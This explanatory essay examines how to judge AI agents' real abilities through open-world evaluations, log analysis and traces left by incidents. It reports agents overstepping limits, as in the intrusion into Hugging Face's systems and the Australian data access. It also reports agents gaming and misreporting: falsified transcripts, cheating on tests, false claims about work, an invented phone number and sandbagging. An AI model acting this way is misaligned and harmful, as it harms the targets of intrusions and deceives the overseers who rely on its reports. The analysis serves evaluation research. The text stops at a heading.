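A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software usually grades. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmark scores can both overstate and understate what agents can do in practice.

Benchmark scores can be too high because developers can train a model on any task that is precise enough to grade automatically, and because benchmark questions leak into training data. Benchmarks also leave out much of the mess of real work. Project maintainers would reject many of the agent-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems.

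Benchmark scores can be too low because an agent may fail for an incidental reason, such as a CAPTCHA or a website's limit on requests. With hundreds of tasks, evaluators can't remove such obstacles by hand or give each task a large budget. Benchmarks also measure average performance, whereas early warning of a new ability requires knowing the best an agent can do. Researchers call the effort to get an agent's best performance "elicitation".

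Kapoor and colleagues recommend adding *open-world evaluations*, in which an agent gets a long, messy, real-world task and people judge it mainly by reading its logs closely. They describe five dimensions that distinguish these from benchmarks:

- **Openness:** the agent deals with live users, services or platforms, not a closed test environment.
- **Complexity and duration:** the task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another.
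- **Number of tasks:** there are only one or a few, so people can inspect each closely.
- **Human intervention:** people may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test.
- **Method of evaluation:** the result comes mainly from the logs and not from an average score.

An evaluation does not have to meet all five criteria. Kapoor and colleagues include Anthropic's livestream of Claude playing a Pokémon game because it was a single long task that people judged qualitatively, even though it took place in a closed environment.

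### Publishing an iPhone app

In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the bureaucracy than the programming. The bureaucracy includes certificates, a public privacy policy, compliance questionnaires and Apple's review. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw and had a virtual Mac and the accounts it needed. The researchers fixed faults in the set-up during two dry runs. They told the agent that this was an evaluation and that avoidable requests for help would count against it.

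The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People intervened five times. Four interventions had nothing to do with the agent's ability. For example, OpenClaw crashed once, and Apple blocks software from clicking through two-factor authentication. The fifth was avoidable. The agent could not find login details the researchers had given it earlier. After a team member prompted it, the agent found a stored access key and used that instead of logging in.

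The run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost $25. Nearly all the rest paid for checking every five minutes whether Apple had reached a decision.

The outcome alone shows that the agent could get an app through Apple's process with this much help. Anyone who downloads the app can also find a sound switch that does nothing, and the store page has a badly formatted screenshot.

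When asked for a phone number on Apple's review form, the agent invented one, using a number reserved for fiction, although it had asked for help with the login. The researchers checked on the agent daily but noticed this only when they reviewed the logs later. The logs also contained evidence of an ability that nobody had set out to test. While waiting for Apple, the agent began delegating its checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes without being told to, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400.

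Even with the log, it is unclear whether the invented number reflects the agent's ability. The agent may have used poor judgment, but Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring rule may have encouraged it to avoid asking.

### A shop, a village and two research papers

In 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs put an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. For several weeks it managed stock, set prices and dealt with customers. According to Kapoor and colleagues, it lost a substantial amount of money because it planned poorly, hallucinated (stated invented things as fact) and gave excessive discounts. In a second phase, with newer models and more locations, the shop made a weekly profit, but Wall Street Journal staff still manipulated the agent into giving stock away.

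The profit does not show how much the newer models contributed, because the locations also changed. It also means little without a comparison, such as the profit from adding a fixed margin to every price. Simulations can provide such a comparison. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, in which agents run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Most of the models went broke, and a simple rule that used no AI beat nearly all of them.

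AI Digest has run the AI Village since April 2025, at a cost of about $50,000 a year. Several agents each have a computer and share a group chat, where they pursue open-ended goals such as raising money for charity or finding newsletter subscribers. They have built word games and launched a newsletter, but they have also hallucinated, got stuck in loops and tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Models from late 2025 did noticeably better. The agents can help and mislead one another in the chat, so the results cannot show what each could do alone. The goals also have no set threshold for success.

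In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) graded open-ended work by giving agents the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asking researchers who had written those papers to review the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. But the reviewers scored the agents' papers from 1 to 6, as a leading conference would, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

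Two failures in two attempts are statistically compatible with a success rate as high as 78%, so the evidence for a more general weakness comes from how the agents failed, which Kirgis and colleagues learned from the logs. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When an AI reviewer built into the set-up repeatedly rejected their drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

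A rerun of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, produced most of the same failures, though that agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Agents in late 2026 may be able to do more than these results show, because developers have since released stronger models. Even at the time of the tests, the researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

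### From logs to claims about ability

The logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, too many for anyone to read in full. Researchers have to choose what to look for, and they often use another language model to read the logs. The field had no standard procedure for this analysis, so Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, proposed one in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026). *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends first deciding what the analysis should establish, then checking that the log contains the necessary information, and only then writing and testing a rubric, a set of instructions for deciding whether a log contains a particular behaviour.

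A coding scheme is a list of labels for such behaviours. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, built one from 565 descriptions of agents in research papers. It has 10 main actions, such as planning and retrieving information, divided into 46 narrower actions and 120 specific behaviours. To test whether people apply the labels consistently, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

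κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 18 of 20 items and would have agreed on four by chance, κ is (0.9 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or about 0.88. In the study, two people reached 0.87 for the main actions and 0.72 for the narrower ones. A language model and a person reached 0.74 and 0.71 respectively. These figures are good, but they come from 20 sentences in research papers, which are usually much tidier than an agent's log.

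Gao and colleagues then used the scheme to look for signs of failure in the logs of an agent that repairs software. In one failed run, the agent noted that it should test its change but could not, then submitted it anyway. This pattern occurred in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones. If the pattern were unrelated to failure, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about a third of the time.

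Other schemes are narrower. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists 45 ways research agents fail and sorts 37 of them by stage of the work and underlying cause.

Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, had a language model label the log of a run on one of the two research questions that Kirgis and colleagues used. The model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, using categories such as "debugging" and "writing up". All five labels matched for 82% of the outputs. This figure measures only how repeatable the labels are, since labelling every output "debugging" would give 100%. Pilditch and colleagues did not have independent labels from people, which they would have needed to estimate the error rate.

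Only two of the 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising", which fits the reviewers' complaint that the agents' papers lacked new ideas. But each output could have only one main label, so the agent may also have formed hypotheses while doing something else. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that a behaviour was absent.

Logs can also be incomplete. When an agent runs a script, its log records the command but not which files the script reads or which websites it contacts. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, recorded these events from outside the agent, at the operating-system level. They ran 77 tasks three times each with three models. Among the tasks the agent passed every time, it did something unrelated in 18% of cases, read the grading files in 7%, and did not use the guidance the developers had supplied in 17%.

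In one example, an agent had to find the fabricated references in a bibliography. Its guidance was to look up the references in scholarly databases, but the lookups failed or gave unclear results. It instead picked out three references with suspicious identifiers and passed all nine tests. The run showed only that the agent can spot clumsy fakes, though an observer who saw just the result might conclude that it can verify references.

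*Position* uses "equifinality" for different strategies that lead to the same outcome, such as when two negotiators win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. The paper recommends recovering an agent's strategy from its actions. This would help to estimate ability, because the strategy often determines whether a success will carry over to the next task. For example, an agent that detects fakes by their odd identifiers will fail once the fakes are made more carefully.

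### How far can one run be trusted?

One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. The app experiment also had favourable conditions, with dry runs, a generous budget and people ready to help, so typical reliability may be much lower. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports results from ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday tasks involving things like emails, calendars and spreadsheets. On average, agents running on leading models failed to fully complete about four in ten of the tasks.

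Single runs are also a poor way to compare agents. Suppose one agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time and another 50%. If each tries once, the better agent will win 40% of the time, the worse one will win 10% of the time, and they will tie half the time.

Repeating a run later does not solve this problem, because the internet changes. An agent may find a solution online that did not exist a year earlier, possibly in the published logs of a previous evaluation.

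It can also be hard to say what counts as success. Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini used Claude agents, at a cost of about $20,000, to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, and passed 99% of a demanding test suite. But the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those produced by GCC, a standard compiler, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Kapoor and colleagues explain that people disagreed about the result partly because the project had not specified what it was measuring. The result was strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but weaker evidence that they can produce software fit for general use.

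Evaluators also have to decide what counts as help. Kirgis and colleagues list three interventions in their experiment, but the log that Pilditch and colleagues studied contains 57 messages from the human operator, many about permissions. The two groups may have counted differently, or they may have described different runs, since one names the model as Opus 4.8 and the other as Opus 4.7.

The evaluators' expectations can also affect how they read the logs. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and that they may have more readily noticed failures that fitted this view. Their co-authors disagreed about whether the agents had lacked creativity, judgment or the flexibility to abandon an idea.

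Companies that provide agents to customers have much larger samples. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic has cited Claude's rising success rate in open-ended sessions with its programming tool, Claude Code, as evidence that AI is helping to improve itself. A language model judged whether each session succeeded. The success rate depends on what users ask for as well as on the model's ability. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If users come to trust the model more and raise the share of hard tasks from 20% to 60%, its success rate falls from 82% to 66%, even though its ability hasn't changed. Large samples reduce the role of luck, but they don't correct for a changing mix of tasks or for users who guide the agent as it works.

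### What an outsider could have concluded

An outsider usually sees only the finished product, which can be misleading. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 15 research papers each, following up ideas from scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check. Most often, they failed because a paper claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. A reader without those records could easily have overestimated what the agents had done. The two papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had no such problem. Helper agents had invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agents caught every case before the final draft.

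The app experiment involved two kinds of outsider, the public and Apple, and neither had the agent's logs.

| Fact | Could an App Store visitor tell? | Could Apple tell? |
|---|---|---|
| The app works, apart from the sound switch | Yes | Yes |
| The phone number was fictional | No | Only by checking it |
| An agent built and submitted the app | No | Not from the app itself |
| Building and submitting took 45 minutes and $25 | No | No |
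| People intervened five times | No | No |
| The agent cut its own running costs | No | No |

A visitor could have correctly concluded that whoever was behind the app could make a simple program and get it through Apple's review, but could not have told whether this was a person, an agent or both. Even a visitor who knew that an agent had built the app could not have told how many attempts it had needed. Someone who investigates an agent without its operator's cooperation initially lacks similar information.

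## What can be inferred about an unknown agent after an incident?

When an unknown agent breaks into a system, the system's owner has to work out what the agent was from the traces it left. These conclusions usually go unchecked, because the agent's operator seldom comes forward. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, is an exception. Hugging Face published its conclusions before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The operator then identified itself, and outside researchers read the agents' records.

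### What Hugging Face could tell by 16 July

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system that ran it from start to finish. The intruder carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and its control point moved automatically between public services. Hugging Face used language-model agents to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when it would normally have expected the work to take days.

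Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) explains that the claim was new because in earlier attacks AI had written code or phishing emails or automated individual tasks, but had not run the whole operation. The traces are strong evidence of automation but, as with the Rathbun account, weaker evidence of autonomy, since a person could have ordered the break-in.

Hugging Face thought the harness looked like one built for security research, but it did not know which model was running. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) without restrictions. Both possibilities assume a hostile operator, so they left out the correct explanation, which was that a developer had lost control of its own model during a test.

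### How the operator came to light

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on the day of the disclosure, apparently without suspecting its own agents. Willison (2026) uses a talk that OpenAI gave in August to reconstruct what happened next in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 19 July, OpenAI identified an attack on its own infrastructure and began revoking the credentials involved. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some Hugging Face credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them.

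A matching set of stolen credentials, not the agents' behaviour, identified the operator. By then, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, at least a week had passed since the first problematic behaviour, and Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. Even the company that ran the agents had not recognised them from a public description of what they did.

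OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. The intrusion had happened during an internal test of its models' hacking abilities. OpenAI's later technical report attributed much of the activity to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities. Hugging Face had therefore been right that ordinary usage rules did not restrain the intruder, but it had been mistaken about the reason.

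### What the fuller timeline added

On 27 July Hugging Face followed up with *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, nearly 7,700 of these actions fell on 11 July, and between about 1,100 and 3,900 on each of the other days.

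Few victims would have records as good as Hugging Face's. The agents had used another company's sandbox as a base, and Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from it while shutting them out. It matched those logs to its own and, with the help of an open-weight model, deciphered most of what the agents had encrypted.

Hugging Face also concluded in the timeline that the agent, which it described in the singular, had wanted to steal a test's solutions instead of solving the tasks. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to find and exploit flaws in software. The only customer content they had accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. The conclusion was reasonable, but Hugging Face reached it after OpenAI had explained what the test was.

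### What the agents' own records showed

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. They describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also had a copy of a message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, that the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems.

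OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Their instructions were to use only one specified flaw in the program they were testing, so no person had ordered an attack on Hugging Face. But many took orders from other agents. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point worked on something that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

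The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, which was not quite the motive Hugging Face had inferred. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually stuck on such tasks. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, so most didn't need an answer key. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. The five datasets fit either motive, and only the agents' messages and reasoning could show which was right.

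The agents' belief was also false. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts and would have accepted the answers they already had, so hundreds of capable agents spent days trying to get round a check that did not exist. Somebody who looked only at what the agents broke into would miss this mistake, which is relevant to assessing their judgment. Testing the belief would have had a serious drawback, though, because an agent stopped running once it submitted an answer.

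Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified some of the records. In at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), the log showed a different command from the one the agent had run, or output that the command had not produced. The agents did this to deceive the scorer, not human investigators, but a person would have read the same transcripts. The researchers found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler cases.

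Another weakness of the investigation is that the researchers left most of the reading to a language model, as is common with long logs. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The agents reading the logs overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that the summaries may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the investigated agents were, which would make any estimate of their ability too high.

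*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things that Cotra, one of the investigators, had misjudged before investigating, despite having read the public reports. The table combines three of them with Hugging Face's inferences.

| Inference | Did it hold? | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous agent system ran the intrusion (Hugging Face, 16 July) | Yes, though it consisted of hundreds of separate agents | The agents' instructions and transcripts |
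| The harness looked like one for security research (Hugging Face, 16 July) | Roughly; the agents were taking a hacking test | OpenAI's disclosure |
| The model was either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one (Hugging Face, 16 July) | No; most agents ran on an unreleased research model | OpenAI's disclosure and technical report |
| The aim was to steal the test's solutions (Hugging Face, 27 July) | Partly; the agents wanted to cheat, but mainly by understanding the scorer | The agents' reasoning and messages |
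| A few agents, or one with helpers, were responsible (Cotra, beforehand) | No; about 700 took part | Transcripts and the message board |
| Reports of agents "leaving notes" referred to something incidental (Cotra, beforehand) | No; they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files | A copy of the message board |
| Agents would not make sophisticated efforts to falsify their records (Cotra, beforehand) | No; about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries | The transcripts themselves |

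Hugging Face was mostly right about what it could see directly. The failed inferences all concern events on OpenAI's side, which no outsider could observe.

### Speed, numbers and skill

The overall rate of actions in the logs does not show how fast any one agent worked. The logs record 17,600 actions over about 108 hours, or one every 22 seconds, day and night, which could look like the work of a single very fast attacker. Divided among 700 agents, that is about 25 actions each, or one every four hours, which a person could easily manage. The agents did work faster than that, since most joined late and did much that these logs don't include. But even if each agent's speed were known, it would not be evidence of ability.

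Using many agents also makes success more likely, just as repeated attempts by one agent do. If 700 agents each try a difficult step once, independently, with a 1 in 200 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or about 97%. A victim who sees only the success might conclude that the intruder can perform the step reliably, although no single agent can.

The agents at Hugging Face read one another's messages, so they were not independent. Early on 11 July, one agent found an initial way into the company's systems. Another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds more then joined the attack. Those who used the posted method showed that they could follow and adapt instructions, but not that they could have found the method themselves.

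The agent that found it had also discovered working Hugging Face credentials the day before. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, so this one was probably luckier, better informed or working with a larger budget, rather than unusually able, as two such finds would suggest of a person. The finds are better evidence of what the model can do in some of many attempts than of any difference in ability between the agents.

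It also matters whether the observer wants to estimate the ability of the group or of a single agent. A company under attack can treat the group as one opponent, since it needs to know what the whole group might do next, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what one agent can do. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached even with much more time. They add that, without further experiments, it is hard to tell how difficult those milestones were.

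Recovering from an error is better evidence of ability than speed, because the agent has to notice that something went wrong and choose a different approach. But a simple script can also work through a list of alternatives, so recovery is good evidence only if the new approach takes account of what went wrong. Some recoveries at Hugging Face were sensible and others were not. When the site rejected agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server, several looked for the cause and a way round it. When the agents lost their access on 13 July, one misread the error message as a sign that a service was overloaded and decided to wait, which from outside would have looked like giving up.

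### Agents that leave traces on public sites

Since September 2026, volunteers and researchers have looked for similar agents in public records. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx et al., 2026) describes about 18,000 posts on a small, volunteer-run German wiki, which agents had used to share answers during a test that required looking things up on the web. The posts explain much of what the agents were doing, so the task and the cooperation are far easier to infer than from timing alone. The agents also said they were OpenAI's, but such a claim is weak evidence by itself, as it was for gpt2-chatbot.

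Within hours of the first news report, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing sites that the report had not mentioned. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller had given the published data to an AI agent and told it to search for the same fingerprints. This search efficiently finds more agents like the known ones, but it will miss agents that behave differently or leave few traces.

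Disruptive agents are also more likely to be noticed. OpenAI began its first security investigation on 5 July because agents had overloaded an internal system and caused an outage the day before. An outage suggests that there were many agents, but it doesn't show that they were capable, and a single careful agent would not have caused it. The known incidents are therefore a poor sample for judging how capable such agents generally are.

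Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, and their collaborators used records from urlquery.net, a web security service that scans pages on request. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026), they describe about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, and grade their evidence as higher or moderate confidence. They trace agent activity back to at least 6 March and possibly to November 2025. They also identify three attempts to hack providers of public data.

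*Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Transluce attributed two cyberattacks to OpenAI's agents, one against an Australian health statistics agency and one against the website Data USA. OpenAI acknowledged the Australian activity and said it had occurred during an internal evaluation with questions about Australia. This confirmed one of the attributions Transluce had made from public traces. It is still unclear who ran the agents behind a third attempt, against a digital library at the University of New Mexico, although they behaved similarly.

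The Australian traces also contain signs of persistence. When public sources did not have the answers, the agents looked for private data. After Cloudflare blocked two attempts, they turned to a different server and got past its bot filters. The public scanning service recorded what the agents requested, but its records could not fully show how far they got. A server's owner can check what data left it. In their summary, Cable and colleagues refer to attempted hacks, whereas Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agents had downloaded non-public statistics, though no patient data.

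*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), published a week later by the same group, describes much cruder behaviour. The agents made two rudimentary attempts to hack government sites, and both failed. The researchers found no case of agents obtaining non-public information from the sites. The agents may have been more capable than these attempts suggest. They were working through services meant for scanning or archiving pages, which limited what they could do, and they may have tried a crude approach first because it took the least effort.

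In other cases, investigators can recognise the task but little else. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a volunteer's October 2026 report of what may be agents searching historical newspapers in five archives, and gives the model and operator as unknown. The searches suggest what someone wanted to find, but a reader cannot tell how well the agents searched without knowing which articles exist and how many searches failed.

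The companies that interpret such incidents often have something to sell. The head of the security company Checkmarx told Deutscher that organisations should assume AI agents will find weaknesses faster than people do. That may be true, but the Australian case included no comparison with human attackers, and Checkmarx sells defences, so it benefits if customers believe the claim. Hugging Face advised defenders to keep a capable model ready on their own computers, and it runs a leading platform for distributing such models. These interests are a reason to separate what the traces show, such as thousands of automated actions, from claims about the attacker's skill, though they do not make the findings wrong.

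### The false tip in Philadelphia

An agent can also act on a public site without anyone noticing that it is an agent. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune reported the case in October. The tip was marked as spam, and detecting and reporting the incident took about two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

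The spam label was a fair judgment of the tip's value, but it gave nobody a reason to ask who or what had sent it. Hugging Face had thousands of actions to analyse, whereas the police had one message, which could not show rhythm, parallel actions or recovery from errors. The message was also almost no evidence of ability, because a person, a much weaker model or a simple script could have submitted the same text. Connecting it to Claude required the model's own logs, which Anthropic held.

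## Can an agent look more or less able than it is?

Some agents give a false impression of their ability, though nobody had disguised the one that sent the Philadelphia tip. The operator may want the false impression, or the agent may have its own reason to give it. Looking less able is easier than looking more able, because an agent only has to fail. To look more able, it has to present others' good work as its own or claim work it has not done.

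### Looking more able

An agent can look more able than it is by cheating, as well as by borrowing work from a person, a text or a stronger program. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, checked five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its detection software may have missed some attempts. It had also misconfigured one task, making it impossible to solve, and the model working on that task ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. Passing a task by cheating overstates an agent's ability at that task, though it may show a different ability, such as finding a way into the scoring system.

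False claims about work take less effort than cheating, but they fail once somebody checks the work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes nearly missing some false claims by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An automated grader had marked several of the model's solutions as cheating, and peralice at first blamed the grader because the model's explanations seemed honest. A closer look showed that the code used different numbers from those in the explanations, which changed what the solutions did. Someone who had read only the explanations would have overestimated the work.

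### Why failure is weaker evidence

Suppose 80% of strong agents and 2% of weak ones solve a certain task. An unknown agent's success then favours "strong" by 40 to 1 (0.80/0.02). If all agents try, a failure favours "weak" by about 5 to 1 (0.98/0.20).

If half of the strong agents hide their ability and always fail, strong agents as a group fail 60% of the time. A weak agent is then only about 1.6 times as likely to fail as a strong one (0.98/0.60). An observer who initially thought both kinds equally likely would, after one failure, put the chance that the agent is strong at 38%, compared with 17% if all agents tried.

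Repeating the task hardly helps, because an agent hiding its ability will fail every time. The table gives the odds after one attempt and after three. Its last column covers the opposite deception, in which one in ten weak agents has help that solves the task 80% of the time.

| Evidence | All agents try, without help | Half the strong agents hide their ability | One weak agent in ten has help |
|---|---|---|---|
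| One success | 40 to 1 for "strong" | 20 to 1 for "strong" | 8 to 1 for "strong" |
| Three successes | 64,000 to 1 for "strong" | 32,000 to 1 for "strong" | 10 to 1 for "strong" |
| One failure | 5 to 1 for "weak" | 1.6 to 1 for "weak" | 4.5 to 1 for "weak" |
| Three failures | 118 to 1 for "weak" | 1.9 to 1 for "weak" | 106 to 1 for "weak" |

If only one strong agent in ten hid its ability, three failures would favour "weak" by about 9 to 1, close to the 10 to 1 for three successes in the last column. So the asymmetry depends mostly on how easy each deception is. Any agent can fail on purpose and usually loses little by it, whereas a weak agent that wants to look strong needs help from a person or program that can do the task and is available every time.

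### Do models fail on purpose?

*Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told a model to sandbag or gave it a reason to.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two experiments in which a model underperformed. In one, the instructions required the model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model complied, although it gave the right answers under other instructions. This shows that it could fail selectively when told to, but not that it would choose to. In the other experiment, the model had the goal of advancing mathematics and learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. It did worse than it had without that information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Nobody had told it to fail, but the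 researchers had supplied both the goal and the threat.

*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a similar threat and also instructs the model to underperform covertly. It counts a question as sandbagged only if the answer is wrong and a second model, after reading the whole transcript including the reasoning, judges the error to be deliberate. A wrong answer alone isn't enough because the model's true ability may be unknown. An observer on a public website usually has only the wrong answer to go on.

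According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that there was not yet evidence that they did so spontaneously. That was in January 2026, before the current models came out.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one team could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in five models prepared by another team. Two of the models, both based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, had been trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, a sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test, which proved that it had the ability. The other three models did not sandbag, but some had odd habits, such as using too many double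 negatives, that could arouse suspicion.

The second team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It could question the models, read their answers and examine their internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

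These models were probably harder to catch than one that sandbags for its own reasons. They had learned to underperform through training, so they did not need to reason about it in writing, and the first team was trying to fool the second. In a trial round with simpler models, the testers did much better by reading transcripts and asking questions, though they still missed one sandbagger. Five models are also too few to estimate a detection rate. But the testers had far better access than a forum moderator gets, and their most common mistake was to suspect models that were doing their best.

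### A survey respondent that hides what it knows

An agent that answers online surveys has a practical reason to look less able than it is. Survey companies pay people for their answers and reject accounts they take for machines. An agent can reveal that it is a machine by doing something no ordinary person can do.

For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to answer surveys by itself. For each survey, the program received a persona that included an age, income, home state and education level. Westwood also gave it about 500 words of general instructions, which told it to imitate realistic human limitations but did not explain how to answer particular questions. He repeated each main experiment 300 times with new personas.

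The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions that catch careless people and simple bots. When one question asked humans to type the number 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the program typed 17 every time.

Westwood also tried "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for a language model but very hard for nearly all people. They included quoting the US Constitution exactly, writing FORTRAN code and translating into Mandarin. The program declined 97.7% of them. It attempted a calculus problem most often, but still declined it 88.3% of the time, and the few attempts came mainly from personas with postgraduate degrees.

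Westwood adjusted the instructions on these same questions until the program did well, so the 97.7% shows what an operator can achieve with known questions, not how the program would respond to new ones. The results on US state capitals are better evidence of that, because Westwood had stopped changing the instructions by then. Personas with a postgraduate degree named 95.5% of the capitals correctly, while those who had not finished high school named 30.0%.

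The same model gave both sets of answers. On the item response theory scale, with a slope of 1, the two results are 3.9 units of ability apart. An observer who saw only the least educated personas would have estimated the character's ability, not the program's. Those personas also misspelled words more than three times as often as the college-educated ones, which would have supported the mistake.

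The imitation was not perfect. Across all personas, the program got 74.8% of the capitals right, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person. But someone would have to compare many respondents to notice this.

Researchers dispute how often this happens in real surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood overstates the threat and mixes up separate risks. PNAS, which published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. One member of the group works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that found no such infiltration yet. Two of the study's authors also work for Prolific, though an outside researcher called the analysis rigorous.

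None of this contradicts Westwood's main result, which concerns what such a program can do. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman describes finding that some apparent bots were people abroad who knew little English and filled in surveys for money. Many people also use AI to help them answer. In a 2024 Prolific sample that Westwood cites, 34.3% of participants reported using it for open-ended questions.

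### Agents that suspect a test

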